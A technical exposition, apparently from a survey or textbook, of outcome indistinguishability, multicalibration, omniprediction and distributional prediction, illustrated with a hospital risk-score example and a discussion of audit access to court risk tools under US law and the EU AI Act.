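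A distinguisher with queries can delete one illness from the patient's record, submit the edited record to the predictor, and then do the same with the other illness. It answers 1 if the patient is in G and the outcome agrees with what the two scores imply. Real outcomes agree for all 100 members of G, so it answers 1 at a rate of 0.1. Outcomes simulated from the score of 0.45 agree for about 50 of them, so the advantage is almost 0.05. Without queries, a distinguisher would have to predict outcomes for the single-illness patients itself, which may take more computation than it is allowed.

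The definition gives a distinguisher one patient at a time, whereas a board reads many files, but one-file tests are enough if their tolerance is stricter. A predictor that passes all the one-file tests at a tolerance of ε/m also passes the tests on m files at ε. For a board with 100 files and a tolerance of 0.1, the one-file tolerance is 0.001. To see why this works, suppose a test on m files has an advantage of ε. Replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, changes the test's rate of answering 1 by ε in total, or ε/m per file on average. A distinguisher that receives one file can reproduce this average change by picking a position at random and filling in the other files itself, using past records and queries.

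### Queries made before the case arrives

Queries give an auditor extra power because the auditor can choose them after seeing the patient. Dwork and colleagues consider an auditor who can query the program for as long as they like beforehand and keep t bits of notes. The owner then withdraws the program, and the auditor receives one patient's record, outcome and score. This version is called "lunchtime" after an attack in cryptography, in which the attacker uses someone's decryption machine while the owner is at lunch.

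There are only 2^t possible sets of notes. For each one, we can write a distinguisher of the same size that has the notes built in and makes no queries. The one with the auditor's notes gives exactly the auditor's answers, so a predictor that passes all of these distinguishers with sample access also passes the lunchtime auditor. In the example with two illnesses, the useful queries depend on the rest of the patient's record, and short notes cannot hold the answers for every possible record.

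This result concerns which tests exist, and advance testing can still be useful. An auditor who doesn't know which of the 2^t notes is right may need the queries to find out. The developer would also need far more data to rule out every possible note. By the earlier estimate, the hospital needs about 88,000 records per round to check two distinguishers. If each distinguisher could have 1,000 bits of notes, the same formula gives about 14 million records.

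### Why queries make the predictor larger

The same algorithm builds the predictor at every level of access. In each round, distinguishers that make queries get their answers from the current predictor. But the finished predictor has to compute every correction without outside queries, so it must contain a copy of the predictor from the relevant round in place of each query.

Let s_t be the size after t updates. As before, an update needs two runs of the distinguisher and at most s gates of arithmetic. But each run now contains up to q copies of the current predictor, and one more copy supplies the old score. The new size is therefore at most

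2(s + q × s_t) + s_t + s = 3s + (2q + 1) × s_t.

Each update multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, and the number of updates is of order 1/ε², so the total is s × q^O(1/ε²). With distinguishers of 1,000 gates and 10 queries each, and a starting predictor of 1,000 gates, the limit is 24,000 gates after one update, 507,000 after two and about 10.7 million after three. After 33 updates, the number the hospital needed for its two group tests, the limit is about 5 × 10^46. Without queries, it is only 100,000 after 33 updates. A program could store its code once and reuse it, but would still have to run the code that many times to produce one score.

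With code access, the bound on the predictor's size depends on how much of the code the distinguishers can process. If their size grows only with about the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε⁴ is enough. If they do little more than run the code q times, the bound resembles the one for query access, with some extra factors. The doubly exponential bound in the table is for distinguishers whose size can grow as any fixed power of the code's length. Each update can then raise the predictor's size to a power instead of multiplying it. If every update squared the size, a predictor with 1,000 gates would have 10^3072 after ten updates.

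The predictor passes even though these distinguishers are larger than it is, as also happens with the supersimulators of Dwork and Tankala. They explain that earlier arguments against this possibility first fix a size and then construct a function too complicated for any simulator of that size, whereas here Nature's function is fixed before the size is chosen. So even an auditor with the full code and more computing power than the predictor may find nothing wrong with scores that are far from p*.

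### A test that uses the predictor's own answers

Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of the kind in the upper bound for query access is unavoidable. They describe a population for which any predictor that passes certain tests needs a lot of computation, even though the tests themselves need little.

The construction divides the population into m levels of equal size. Each person's outcome is a yes-or-no function of their record, and the function gets harder to compute at each higher level. A test for the lowest level can compute the function itself and check the outcome. At higher levels that would take too much computation, but a test can query the predictor on easier cases from the level below and combine the answers. This works only if the predictor is right about the easier cases, which the tests for the lower levels have already checked.

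Their main candidate for such functions is counting cliques. If each record shows who knows whom among n people, a clique is a set of people who all know one another. Higher levels require counts of larger cliques. The number of cliques of size k can be found by counting the cliques of size k − 1 among each person's acquaintances, adding these counts, and dividing by k, because the sum includes each clique once for each member. For example, if four people all know one another, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs. The sum is 12, and dividing by 3 gives 4 triangles, or cliques of size 3.

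A test can therefore check a count at one level with n questions about the level below, in roughly n³ steps. Outcomes must be yes or no, so the outcome is whether a random selection of the count's binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

On real outcomes, the test for the lowest level outputs 1 for everyone in that level, which is a rate of 1/m. The tolerance is 1/(100m), a hundredth of that rate, so simulated outcomes must be right for at least 99% of the level. A score on the wrong side of 0.5 produces a wrong simulated outcome at least half the time, so at most 2% of the level's scores can be on the wrong side.

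Even a few wrong scores could make the test for the next level give the wrong result, because it makes many queries. The test therefore uses a 2018 method by Goldreich and Rothblum to replace each query with several queries about random networks. The method can recover the right answer even if some of the replies are wrong, and it repeats the procedure and takes a majority vote. This keeps at least 94% of the scores on the right side of 0.5 at every level. At the top level, the same method turns the predictor into a program that counts the largest cliques correctly in every network, so the predictor can't be much faster than the fastest program for counting cliques.

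With networks of 1,000 people and twelve levels, each test takes on the order of 10^9 steps, while counting cliques of size 12 with the fastest method in general use takes about 10^27. A predictor that passes the tests needs nearly that many steps. For this population, this lower bound is almost exact, because a predictor that computes p* would pass. In general, there is still a gap between the lower bound, which has 1/ε in the exponent, and the upper bound, which has 1/ε².

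### The assumptions after 2026

The argument assumes that counting cliques of size k in a graph with n vertices takes at least n^(αk) steps for some fixed α above 0, even for randomized programs. As evidence, Dwork and colleagues noted that a much faster method would refute #ETH, the hypothesis that counting the solutions of certain logical formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables.

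That hypothesis is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic that count the solutions for n variables in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, slightly fewer than exponential. OpenAI announced the first refutation on 26 October 2026. Fast clique counting would have refuted #ETH, so #ETH was a reason to believe the assumption about cliques. That reason is gone, but the assumption has not been disproved, because the failure of #ETH does not by itself give a fast way to count cliques.

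The standard method for cliques in ordinary networks runs in time n^(ωk/3), where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 (Fischer 2026, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*). The running time is therefore at most n^(0.75k), and the exponent still grows in proportion to k. Fischer's algorithm, which AI found almost entirely, handles cliques in more general structures, where links join three or more people. It is faster than exhaustive search, but its exponent is also proportional to k. An improvement of this kind reduces α and weakens the bound for predictors without removing it. The theorem relates the computation a predictor needs to the computation needed to count cliques, so it would become empty only if counting large cliques took about as little computation as counting small ones.

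Still, the assumption now deserves less confidence than it did in 2021. Fischer lists several hypotheses about the difficulty of computing problems that AI-assisted work refuted within weeks. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the failed hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990.

Dwork and colleagues prove a second lower bound under a much safer assumption. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and BPP is the class that it can solve quickly with the help of random choices. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally believe, then for some population no fast predictor passes a certain collection of fast query tests. The new algorithms for logical formulas don't undermine this assumption, since they are far too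 slow to count as fast in this sense. But the result is less practical because it uses a smaller tolerance, which shrinks as the records get longer, and a Nature whose probabilities take exponential time to compute.

### Should auditors of court scores be able to query the program?

Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should have at least query access, and Rothblum repeats the argument in his survey. The theorem supports this because, in the clique population, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε² passes every sample-access test of size s. With enough levels, the predictor is too small to count the largest cliques, so some query test that takes about the same amount of computation exposes it. An auditor with the same computing resources who saw only files and scores would approve it.

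This proves that such cases exist, but not that court scores are among them. Nothing suggests that reoffending depends on people's records the way these outcomes depend on cliques. Many risk scores are also simple. A score based on ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible records, and a large file of past cases with their scores would include almost all the common ones. The auditor could then look up a score instead of submitting a query. The argument applies better to programs that use long, detailed records, because no file covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

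The theorem doesn't cover the most familiar use of queries in an audit. An auditor might submit a defendant's record twice, changing only the recorded sex, to see whether the score moves. This test ignores the outcome, so it outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes and has no advantage in telling them apart, however much the score moves. The result may be important, but outcome indistinguishability doesn't measure it.

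Practical reasons for query access may matter more. The auditors of the face software ran it on balanced sets of photographs that they had put together beforehand. In principle the owners could have supplied the same results as a list, but the auditors would have had to trust it. An owner who chooses which past cases to release can also leave out the groups that the program serves badly.

When a predictor fails a query test, the developer can correct it for that test, but the corrected predictor is about 2q + 1 times as large. The lower bound means that for some populations no predictor of reasonable size passes every query test that takes little computation, so failing one doesn't prove that the developer could have done much better overall. Queries also can't supply information that the records lack. Rothblum points out that a set of recorded features may be informative for the general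 population but leave out what matters for a protected group. An auditor would need other data about that group to find this out.

### What the law allows

In the United States, a defendant may have no access to the program that scored their risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, although the company kept its method secret. The court required a written warning about the tool's limitations.

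The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Its high-risk category includes systems that police use to assess the risk of reoffending and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the later date applies, an authority can't hold a provider to them in late 2026.

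Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. Where the data include outcomes and the authority can obtain the scores, this is roughly sample access. Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the enforcing authority to organise technical testing of the system. Such testing comes closest to query access, but the Act doesn't say whether testers may choose each query after seeing a case, which is the freedom that matters in the theorem.

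These powers belong to public authorities. The Act doesn't give journalists, independent researchers or defence lawyers a right to query a system, although people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Providers of most systems in these categories assess their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to examine those systems before they go into use.

The enforcing authority can also obtain source code, but only on a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess compliance, and must have exhausted the checks that the data and documentation allow or found them insufficient. The separation between sample access and query access is a general reason to expect that such checks can be insufficient, but the authority would still have to show this for the particular system.

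## What do groups gain when scores become decisions?

Auditors examine a program's scores, but only the resulting decision affects the patient. The hospital sends home everyone who scores 0.5 or more, so lowering a patient's score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change their care, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 gets them treated.

The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A cut-off of 0.5 suits a hospital that thinks sending home a patient who needed treatment is as bad as treating one who would have recovered anyway. Gopalan and Hu explain the general rule with an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without it in the rain has a loss of 0.9, it is best to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Similarly, a hospital that assigned a loss of 0.9 to wrongly sending a patient home and 0.1 to unnecessary treatment would send home only patients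 who score 0.9 or more. Someone who has only calibrated scores does best by treating them as true probabilities in this way. But calibrated scores can still fail a group, as the hospital's uniform score of 0.9 does.

### A correction that changes no decision

At a tolerance of 0.01, Dwork and colleagues' algorithm stopped with G's score at 0.547, so the hospital still sends everyone in G home. A score below 0.5 would cut the share of wrong decisions in G from 55% to 45%.

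| Score for everyone in G | Average squared error in G | Decision | Wrong decisions in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (uncorrected) | 0.450 | Send home | 55% |
| 0.547 (tolerance 0.01) | 0.257 | Send home | 55% |
| 0.4996 (tolerance 0.005) | 0.250 | Treat | 45% |
| 0.45 (exact rate) | 0.2475 | Treat | 45% |

Most of the improvement in squared error came before any decision changed. Halving the tolerance takes 13 more updates and barely lowers the squared error, but it moves the score just below the cut-off, so ten more members of G get the right decision. The hospital that assigns a loss of 0.9 to wrongly sending someone home would have gained sooner, because its cut-off is 0.9 and the first update, to 0.8775, would have got all of G treated.

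A limit on the score's error does limit the harm. If all members of a group have the same score, and that score is off by d and on the wrong side of 0.5, the group's real rate is within d of 0.5. The error rates of the two possible decisions then differ by at most 2d. For G, the score is off by 0.097, so the limit is 0.194, and the actual difference is 0.10.

### Competing with the best rule for each group

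Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a standard for the decisions themselves. It starts from a loss function, a collection of groups and a benchmark class of rules. A predictor meets the standard at tolerance ε if, for every group g in the collection,

loss of the predictor on g ≤ lowest loss on g of any rule in the class + ε.

The best rule can differ from group to group. Suppose the hospital's benchmark class contains only two rules, "send everyone home" and "treat everyone". Sending everyone home is best for the majority, with 5% errors, and treating everyone is best for G, with 45% errors. At a tolerance of 0.05, neither rule is good enough for both groups. A predictor that treats G and sends the others home is not in the class, but it matches the best rule's error rate in each group.

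The choice of tolerance matters as much for decisions as it did for the scores. At a tolerance of 0.1, the hospital may keep sending all of G home, because the excess of 0.10 is just within the limit.

If no groups overlap, a developer can find the best rule for each group and combine them. Overlapping groups are harder, because one person may belong to two groups with different best rules. For the error rate, and for any other loss that is an average over individuals, there is always in principle a single rule that is best for every group, which is to make the best decision given each person's true probability.

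### Losses that make the standard impossible

Other losses can put overlapping groups in conflict. Rothblum and Yona construct a case with a loss that counts errors and adds a penalty whenever two people who are similar under a given measure receive different answers. Suppose that, in a population of 100, 80 people belong only to group S, 10 only to group T, and 10 to both. The true answer is no for the 80 and yes for the other 20, and the 80 and the 10 shared members are similar under the measure. If the penalty is heavy, the best rule for S is to answer no for everyone in S, which is wrong for one in nine of them. The best rule for T is to answer yes for everyone in T, which is never wrong, so the two rules give the 10 shared members different answers.

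Rothblum and Yona then identify which losses avoid this problem. They assume that, for one person with a given true probability, a single prediction minimises the loss. The standard is then achievable for every collection of groups and every benchmark class exactly when a fixed rule converts each person's true probability into the best prediction for them, whatever the rest of the population is like. For the error rate, the rule is to predict yes at 0.5 or above. Such a rule is necessary because a collection can include every individual as a group of one, along with the whole population. A predictor must then be best for each individual, and if different predictions would be better for the population as a whole, no predictor can satisfy all the groups.

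Learning such a predictor from data also requires that a sample of reasonable size give a good estimate of the loss. A weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates doesn't meet this requirement, because the false positive rate is an average over people whose outcome is negative. If they are very rare, a sample may contain none of them.

### The comparison as a distinguisher

Rothblum and Yona show that outcome indistinguishability is enough to meet the standard for losses that satisfy these conditions. They build one distinguisher for each pair of a group g and a rival rule h from the benchmark class. Each distinguisher receives a batch of records with outcomes and scores.

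1. Keep only the members of g.
2. Convert their scores into decisions and calculate the loss of those decisions on the outcomes in the batch.
3. Calculate the loss of h on the same people and outcomes.
4. Answer 1 if the loss from the scores is less than the loss of h plus a margin of ε/2, and 0 otherwise.

When the outcomes are simulated, the scores are their true probabilities, so no rival can do better except by luck in the sample. If the batch is large enough, the distinguisher almost always outputs 1. An outcome-indistinguishable predictor must get almost the same result on real outcomes, so its decisions are also nearly as good as the rival's there. Half of ε is allotted to the margin and half to sampling error.

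In the hospital example, the group is G, the rival is "treat everyone", and ε is 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.05. A batch of 100,000 patients contains about 10,000 members of G. With a uniform score of 0.9, sending them home is wrong for about 10% of the simulated outcomes and treating them is wrong for about 90%, so the distinguisher outputs 1. On real outcomes, sending them home is wrong for 55% and treating them is wrong for 45%, so it outputs 0. Its advantage is almost 1, compared with 0.045 for the test on one patient at a time.

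The corrected score of 0.547 fails in the same way. On simulated outcomes, sending G home is wrong for 45.3% and treating is wrong for 54.7%, but on real outcomes treating is better by 10 points. With a tolerance of 0.1, the definition allows the decision to send G home, but the tests that Rothblum and Yona use to reach that tolerance reject the decision because their margin is half that size.

The batches must contain enough members of the smallest group, so they must be larger when that group makes up a smaller share of the population. The number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and rival rules.

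Rothblum and Yona warn that the choice of groups and the choice of rules can both be manipulated. Someone who wants to discriminate can delete the features that define a group, or fill the benchmark class with rules that are bad for that group. If the hospital's benchmark class contained only the rule "send everyone home", its original program would meet the standard for every group at a tolerance of zero.

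### Simpler ways to get there

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, calculate that the number of records needed for the outcome indistinguishability approach grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the tolerance ε requires 256 times as many. They offer more direct methods for losses that are averages over individuals.

One of these, called PREPEND, produces a list of instructions. It starts with a single rule for everyone and looks for a group on which some rule in the class does clearly better than the current list. It then puts "if the person is in this group, use this rule" at the top and searches again. The hospital would start with "send everyone home", find that treating does better for G, and finish with "if in G, treat; otherwise send home". A new instruction can override earlier ones for people in several groups. The process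 must still end, because each addition lowers the error over the whole population by the group's share times its gain. For G that is 0.1 × 0.10, or one percentage point.

These lists are easy to read, but they need more records than the best possible method. Tosh and Hsu's second method comes close to the best, but its predictor is more complicated and makes some choices at random. Its excess loss on a group shrinks with the square root of the number of records from that group, much as if the developer had known in advance which group mattered and trained on it alone. If the class contains, for each group, a rule that is never wrong for that group, a fairly simple method is enough, and the excess shrinks faster, in proportion to the number of records.

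Tosh and Hsu also show that multiaccuracy alone cannot do this job well. Its guarantee for a group is useful only if some rule has a low error rate on that group. For example, the predictor that swapped the scores of G's two halves passes the group test, but its decisions have an error rate in G 30 percentage points higher than if the hospital treated everyone in the group.

### One predictor for many decisions

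All of this assumes the developer knows the loss, but many people may use the same scores, and their losses differ. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk score that intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries all use. The doctors have to act quickly and care mostly about whether the prediction is right, while the actuaries need precise probabilities.

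An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can serve users with different losses. Each user takes the actions that would be best for their loss if the predictor's scores were the true probabilities. For every loss in a stated family, the resulting average loss is at most ε above that of the best rule in a benchmark class, even though the best rule may differ from one loss to another. The true probabilities p* would satisfy this for any losses and any class. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 and showed that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) point out in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that achieving omniprediction through multicalibration takes a lot of data.

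*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct explanation of omniprediction, based on a condition called loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI. For each loss and each rival rule, a distinguisher calculates the rival's loss minus the loss from following the scores, and outputs this difference instead of 1 or 0. A predictor satisfies loss OI if the average output is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes. On simulated outcomes the scores are the true probabilities, so the average cannot be negative. It therefore cannot be far below zero on real outcomes either, which means no rival does much better than following the scores, as omniprediction requires.

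The calculation for the hospital's uniform score uses wrong decisions as the loss and compares against a rule that treats everyone in G and sends everyone else home.

| Share of wrong decisions, all patients | Real outcomes | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Following the scores (send all home) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rival (treat G, send the rest home) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Rival minus scores | −0.01 | 0.08 |

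Omniprediction concerns only the real outcomes, where the uniform score does 0.01 worse than the rival, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.02. Loss OI compares the two columns, which differ by 0.09 in the last row, so the uniform score fails.

### Why calibration and multiaccuracy are enough

Passing a test that uses a record and a score together can require full multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues noticed that the loss OI distinguisher is the difference between the loss from following the scores, which depends only on the score and the outcome, and the rival's loss, which depends only on the record and the outcome. If each loss is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes, so is their difference.

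For any action, let ∂ be its loss after a yes outcome minus its loss after a no outcome. Replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the average loss by the average of

(y − p(x)) × ∂(action taken for x),

where x is the person's record and y the real outcome. When the action comes from the score, ∂ is a function of the score alone, and calibration makes the average close to zero. When the action comes from a rival rule, ∂ is a function of the record, and multiaccuracy for the functions obtained in this way does the same. Neither condition refers to a group and a score at once.

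In the hospital, ∂ is −1 for sending a patient home and +1 for treating them. The uniform score sends everyone home, so the first average is minus the overall gap between outcomes and scores, which is 0. The rival treats G and sends the majority home, so G contributes 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.9) and the majority contributes −0.9 × (0.95 − 0.9), which add up to −0.09. The uniform score is calibrated, and its failure is due entirely to its not being multiaccurate.

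If the rival rules give only yes-or-no answers, calibration plus multiaccuracy for those rules is enough for every bounded loss. If the rules give numbers, the same conditions are still enough for squared loss, logistic loss and related losses. For other losses, multiaccuracy must cover functions that can be far more complicated than the rules, and its efficiency advantage may disappear.

### An omnipredictor with the wrong average

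Most methods for building omnipredictors rely on some such fairness condition, but in October 2026 Casacuberta and colleagues proved that omniprediction does not require one. An omnipredictor can even have the wrong average score over the whole population.

In one example, each record consists of random yes-or-no entries, and the outcome is yes when the number of yes entries is odd. Each rule in the benchmark class copies a single entry, which does not help predict the outcome on its own. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 is multicalibrated for this class, and therefore an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for everyone whose outcome is yes, and leaving the others at 1/2, produces another omnipredictor, but its average score is 3/4, while only half the people have a yes outcome. A hospital that added up such scores to plan its beds would expect 750 recoveries among 1,000 patients and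 see 500.

The new predictor keeps its guarantee because each score either stayed the same or moved towards the true probability. A score that moves this way can cross a decision cut-off only to the correct side. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this for every loss. They then extend the example, with an error in the average score of at least 1/4, to any benchmark class for which some yes-or-no function is almost impossible to predict.

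The example is artificial, since its predictor has to know every outcome to give scores of 1 to the right people, and no ordinary training method would produce it. But it shows that omniprediction doesn't imply calibration, multiaccuracy or multicalibration, because all three require a correct overall average, which this predictor lacks.

For loss OI, by contrast, a form of calibrated multiaccuracy is necessary as well as sufficient. The proof relies on an action whose loss is the same whether the outcome is yes or no. In the hospital, tossing a coin for each patient is such an action, since it is wrong half the time on average either way. If tossing a coin is one of the rivals, its loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes, so its distinguisher can only detect a change in the loss from following the scores. Passing that distinguisher at tolerance α means this loss changes by at most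 α. Every other rival's loss can then change by at most 2α, with one α from the tolerance of that rival's own distinguisher and one from the change in the loss from following the scores.

Good decisions for the whole population do not by themselves protect group G. An omnipredictor's tolerance applies to the average over everyone, so a tolerance of ε allows an excess loss of up to ε/0.1 in a group with a tenth of the population, or 20 points when ε is 0.02. A stricter tolerance doesn't help if the benchmark class has no rule that treats G separately. For example, if the class contains only "send everyone home" and "treat everyone", a uniform score of 0.9, the overall average, is a perfect omnipredictor for every combination of losses, because no rule that treats everyone alike can do better than the decision based on that average.

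Loss OI depends on the class in the same way. The uniform score also satisfies it when the class contains only those two rules, but fails once "treat G, send the rest home" is added. Loss OI requires multiaccuracy only for functions that come from the benchmark class, so it protects a group when the class includes rules that distinguish that group.

### What the weaker guarantee saves in data

Omniprediction also needs less data than calibrated multiaccuracy. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) compares the two for proper losses, which are lowest on average when the score equals the true probability. Any decision problem with known costs yields such a loss. With n records and a benchmark class of dimension d (the measure of richness Hu and colleagues use for group tests), a developer can reduce an omnipredictor's excess loss to about √(d/n), ignoring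 logarithms. This is also the best possible rate for a single loss. The error of calibrated multiaccuracy cannot shrink faster than √(d/n) + n^(−2/5).

Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 records for omniprediction and at least 100,000 for calibrated multiaccuracy. The best method Gibbs and Tibshirani found for calibrated multiaccuracy would need about a million, and it has to check every function in the class one by one.

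Calibrated multiaccuracy places conflicting demands on a predictor. A developer can check calibration only if many people share each score, so the predictor must use few different scores. But multiaccuracy for a continuously varying function, such as age, may require scores that vary with it. The lower bound holds even when multiaccuracy covers only one such function.

Casacuberta and colleagues note that the result depends on measuring calibration by the expected calibration error. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim use a weaker measure, which they call proper calibration, and reach loss OI with the fewest possible records. Some of the extra records are therefore needed to meet the stricter measure of calibration, rather than to protect groups.

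Gibbs and Tibshirani also build an omnipredictor that gives the same person the same score every time, unlike earlier methods with the same efficiency. Every proper loss is a mixture of losses with a single cut-off, so their method finds the best rule for each of many cut-offs and combines the rules into one score. The rules can conflict, as when the rule for a cut-off of 0.9 puts a patient above it but the rule for 0.5 puts the same patient below. The method then looks up how often such patients recovered and sets the score accordingly. In tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, it did about as well as other methods that reach the best rate, and better than those that go through multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy.

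### Every loss and every group at once

Balakrishnan and colleagues combine the two goals in a panpredictor, which must do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for every loss in a very broad family and within every group in a collection. The excess loss allowed in a group is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, because estimates for smaller groups are noisier.

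The guarantee comes from applying step calibration, also called proper calibration, within groups. Ordinary calibration checks the people who received one particular score. Step calibration checks everyone whose score is at most some value, and for each group and rival rule it also checks those for whom the rule's output is below some level. Each check covers more people, so the estimates are more reliable. Up to logarithmic factors, about 1/ε² records are enough if the predictor may choose scores at random, and about 1/ε³ if it may not. The number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and rules, and hardly depends on the number of losses.

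G has a tenth of the patients, so its permitted excess is 3.16 × ε. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.316, and the hospital could keep sending all of G home because the excess from doing so is 0.10. To rule that out, ε has to be below about 0.032. That takes about ten times as many records as an ε of 0.1 if the predictor may choose scores at random, and about thirty times as many if it may not.

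## Can it cover outcomes that are not yes or no?

The hospital also needs to predict what each patient's stay will cost and how many days it will last. When the outcome is yes or no, a single score describes the whole distribution, because a score of 0.45 means yes 45% of the time. But an expected cost of $5,000 could mean that every patient costs about that much, or that half cost almost nothing and the others about $10,000.

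### Two groups with the same average cost

Suppose half of the 900 majority patients cost $4,000 and half cost $6,000, while half of the 100 patients in G cost $1,000 and half cost $9,000. A developer who looks only at the hospital as a whole might predict the same cost distribution for every patient, as in the last column.

| Cost | Majority (900) | Group G (100) | Predicted for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
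| $1,000 | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| $4,000 | 50% | 0% | 45% |
| $6,000 | 50% | 0% | 45% |
| $9,000 | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Variance (in thousands of dollars, squared) | 1 | 16 | 2.5 |

The prediction has the right mean in both groups, so a test that compares average costs has no advantage. But it implies that 5 members of G will cost $9,000, and 50 do. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for members of G who cost $9,000 will output 1 at a rate of 0.05 on real outcomes and 0.005 on simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.045, which happens to equal the group test's advantage against the uniform score of 0.9.

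### Predicting a whole distribution

*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends outcome indistinguishability to outcomes that are not yes or no. (A Bernoulli variable can only be yes or no.) In the strongest version, generative outcome indistinguishability, the predictor gives each person a complete distribution over outcomes, and the simulator draws an outcome from it. The distinguisher receives the person's record, the predicted distribution, and either the real or the simulated outcome. Its advantage in telling real outcomes from simulated ones may again be at most ε. The true distributions always pass, so the standard can always be met in principle.

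A developer might prefer to predict only a mean and a variance for each person and assume a normal distribution. This can fail even with the best choice of mean and variance. If nothing in the records separates the low-cost half of G from the high-cost half, a normal distribution with G's mean and variance gives each member a 38% chance of a cost between $3,000 and $7,000. No real member has a cost in that range, so a test that checks for such costs detects the difference.

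The algorithm for learning whole distributions differs from the one for scores mainly in how it corrects the predictions after finding a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε. For each person, it finds the outcomes on which that distinguisher outputs 1. If the distinguisher outputs 1 more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of those outcomes by e^(ε/2). Otherwise, it divides them by the same factor. It then rescales the person's probabilities to sum to 1.

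In the example, with a tolerance of 0.01, each update multiplies the probability of a $9,000 cost for members of G by about 1.005 before rescaling. After 508 updates, that probability rises from 5% to 40%, and the test's advantage is within the tolerance. The distributions for the majority don't change, because this test never outputs 1 for them.

The proof that the algorithm stops uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared distance. The divergence is the average, over real outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. Each update lowers it by at least ε²/4. If there are N possible outcomes and the initial prediction for everyone is uniform, the divergence starts at no more than log N, so the algorithm makes at most 4 log N/ε² updates.

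The number of records needed grows as log N × log|𝒜|/ε⁴, where |𝒜| is the number of distinguishers. If costs run up to $10,000, recording them in cents instead of whole dollars multiplies N by 100 but raises the number of records by only about half. Computing time is a bigger problem because the time to simulate one patient's outcome grows in proportion to N, so it would take about 100 times as long. Dwork and colleagues therefore advise developers to use what they know about the outcomes, for example that the probabilities vary smoothly. Distinguishers that aren't given the predicted distribution need fewer records, on the order of log|𝒜|/ε², because the algorithm can estimate their rates on real outcomes once and reuse them.

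### Calibrating the variance

Often the hospital needs only an expected cost and some measure of its uncertainty. In *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Jung, Lee and colleagues studied how to calibrate predictions of variance and higher moments within groups. Even the true variances can fail the requirement that, among members of a group with a predicted variance of v, the costs have variance v. Suppose the records do show which members of G will cost $1,000 and which $9,000. Each member's cost then has a variance of 0, but the costs across all 100 members have a variance of 16, measured in thousands of dollars squared.

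The problem arises because the variance of a mixed set includes the differences between people's means. If the means are equal, the overall variance is the average of the individual variances. In the table, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16, or 2.5. Jung and colleagues therefore compare people who have the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance, and require both numbers to be right for these people within every group. The sets of people used to check each prediction then depend on the other prediction, so their algorithm alternates between correcting the means and correcting the variances. They prove that it finishes after a small number of rounds.

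Calibrated variances give prediction intervals that hold within each group. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance is v, at least 80% of outcomes lie within √(v/0.2) of the mean. With the overall variance of 2.5, the interval runs from $1,464 to $8,536. It contains every majority patient's cost, and so 90% of all costs, but no cost in G. With each group's own variance, the majority's interval narrows to between $2,764 and $7,236, and G's extends up to $13,944. G's interval is very wide because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with that variance.

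A high predicted variance can also reveal a problem with the data. Jung and colleagues point out that members of a group will get higher variances if the recorded features predict their outcomes poorly. G's variance of 16 might mean that its costs are hard for anyone to foresee, or that the hospital doesn't record what distinguishes the two halves. The hospital can't tell which from the variance alone, but it can use the variance to identify G as a group to investigate.

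Dwork and colleagues show that testing predicted variances requires comparing people with the same predicted mean. Suppose a predictor assigns every patient's cost a variance of 0. A model could draw each patient's cost once from their true distribution and then always assign them that cost. This model agrees with the predictor, since every individual variance is 0. If the same record rarely appears twice, the model's outcomes also look like real ones. Tests that don't see a predicted mean therefore can't refute the claim that nobody's cost is uncertain.

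A simpler way to get the variance is to subtract the square of the mean from the average squared cost, which does add up correctly across people. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for any statistic that is an average of some function of the outcome, calibration within groups is equivalent to passing tests that depend on the outcome only through that statistic.

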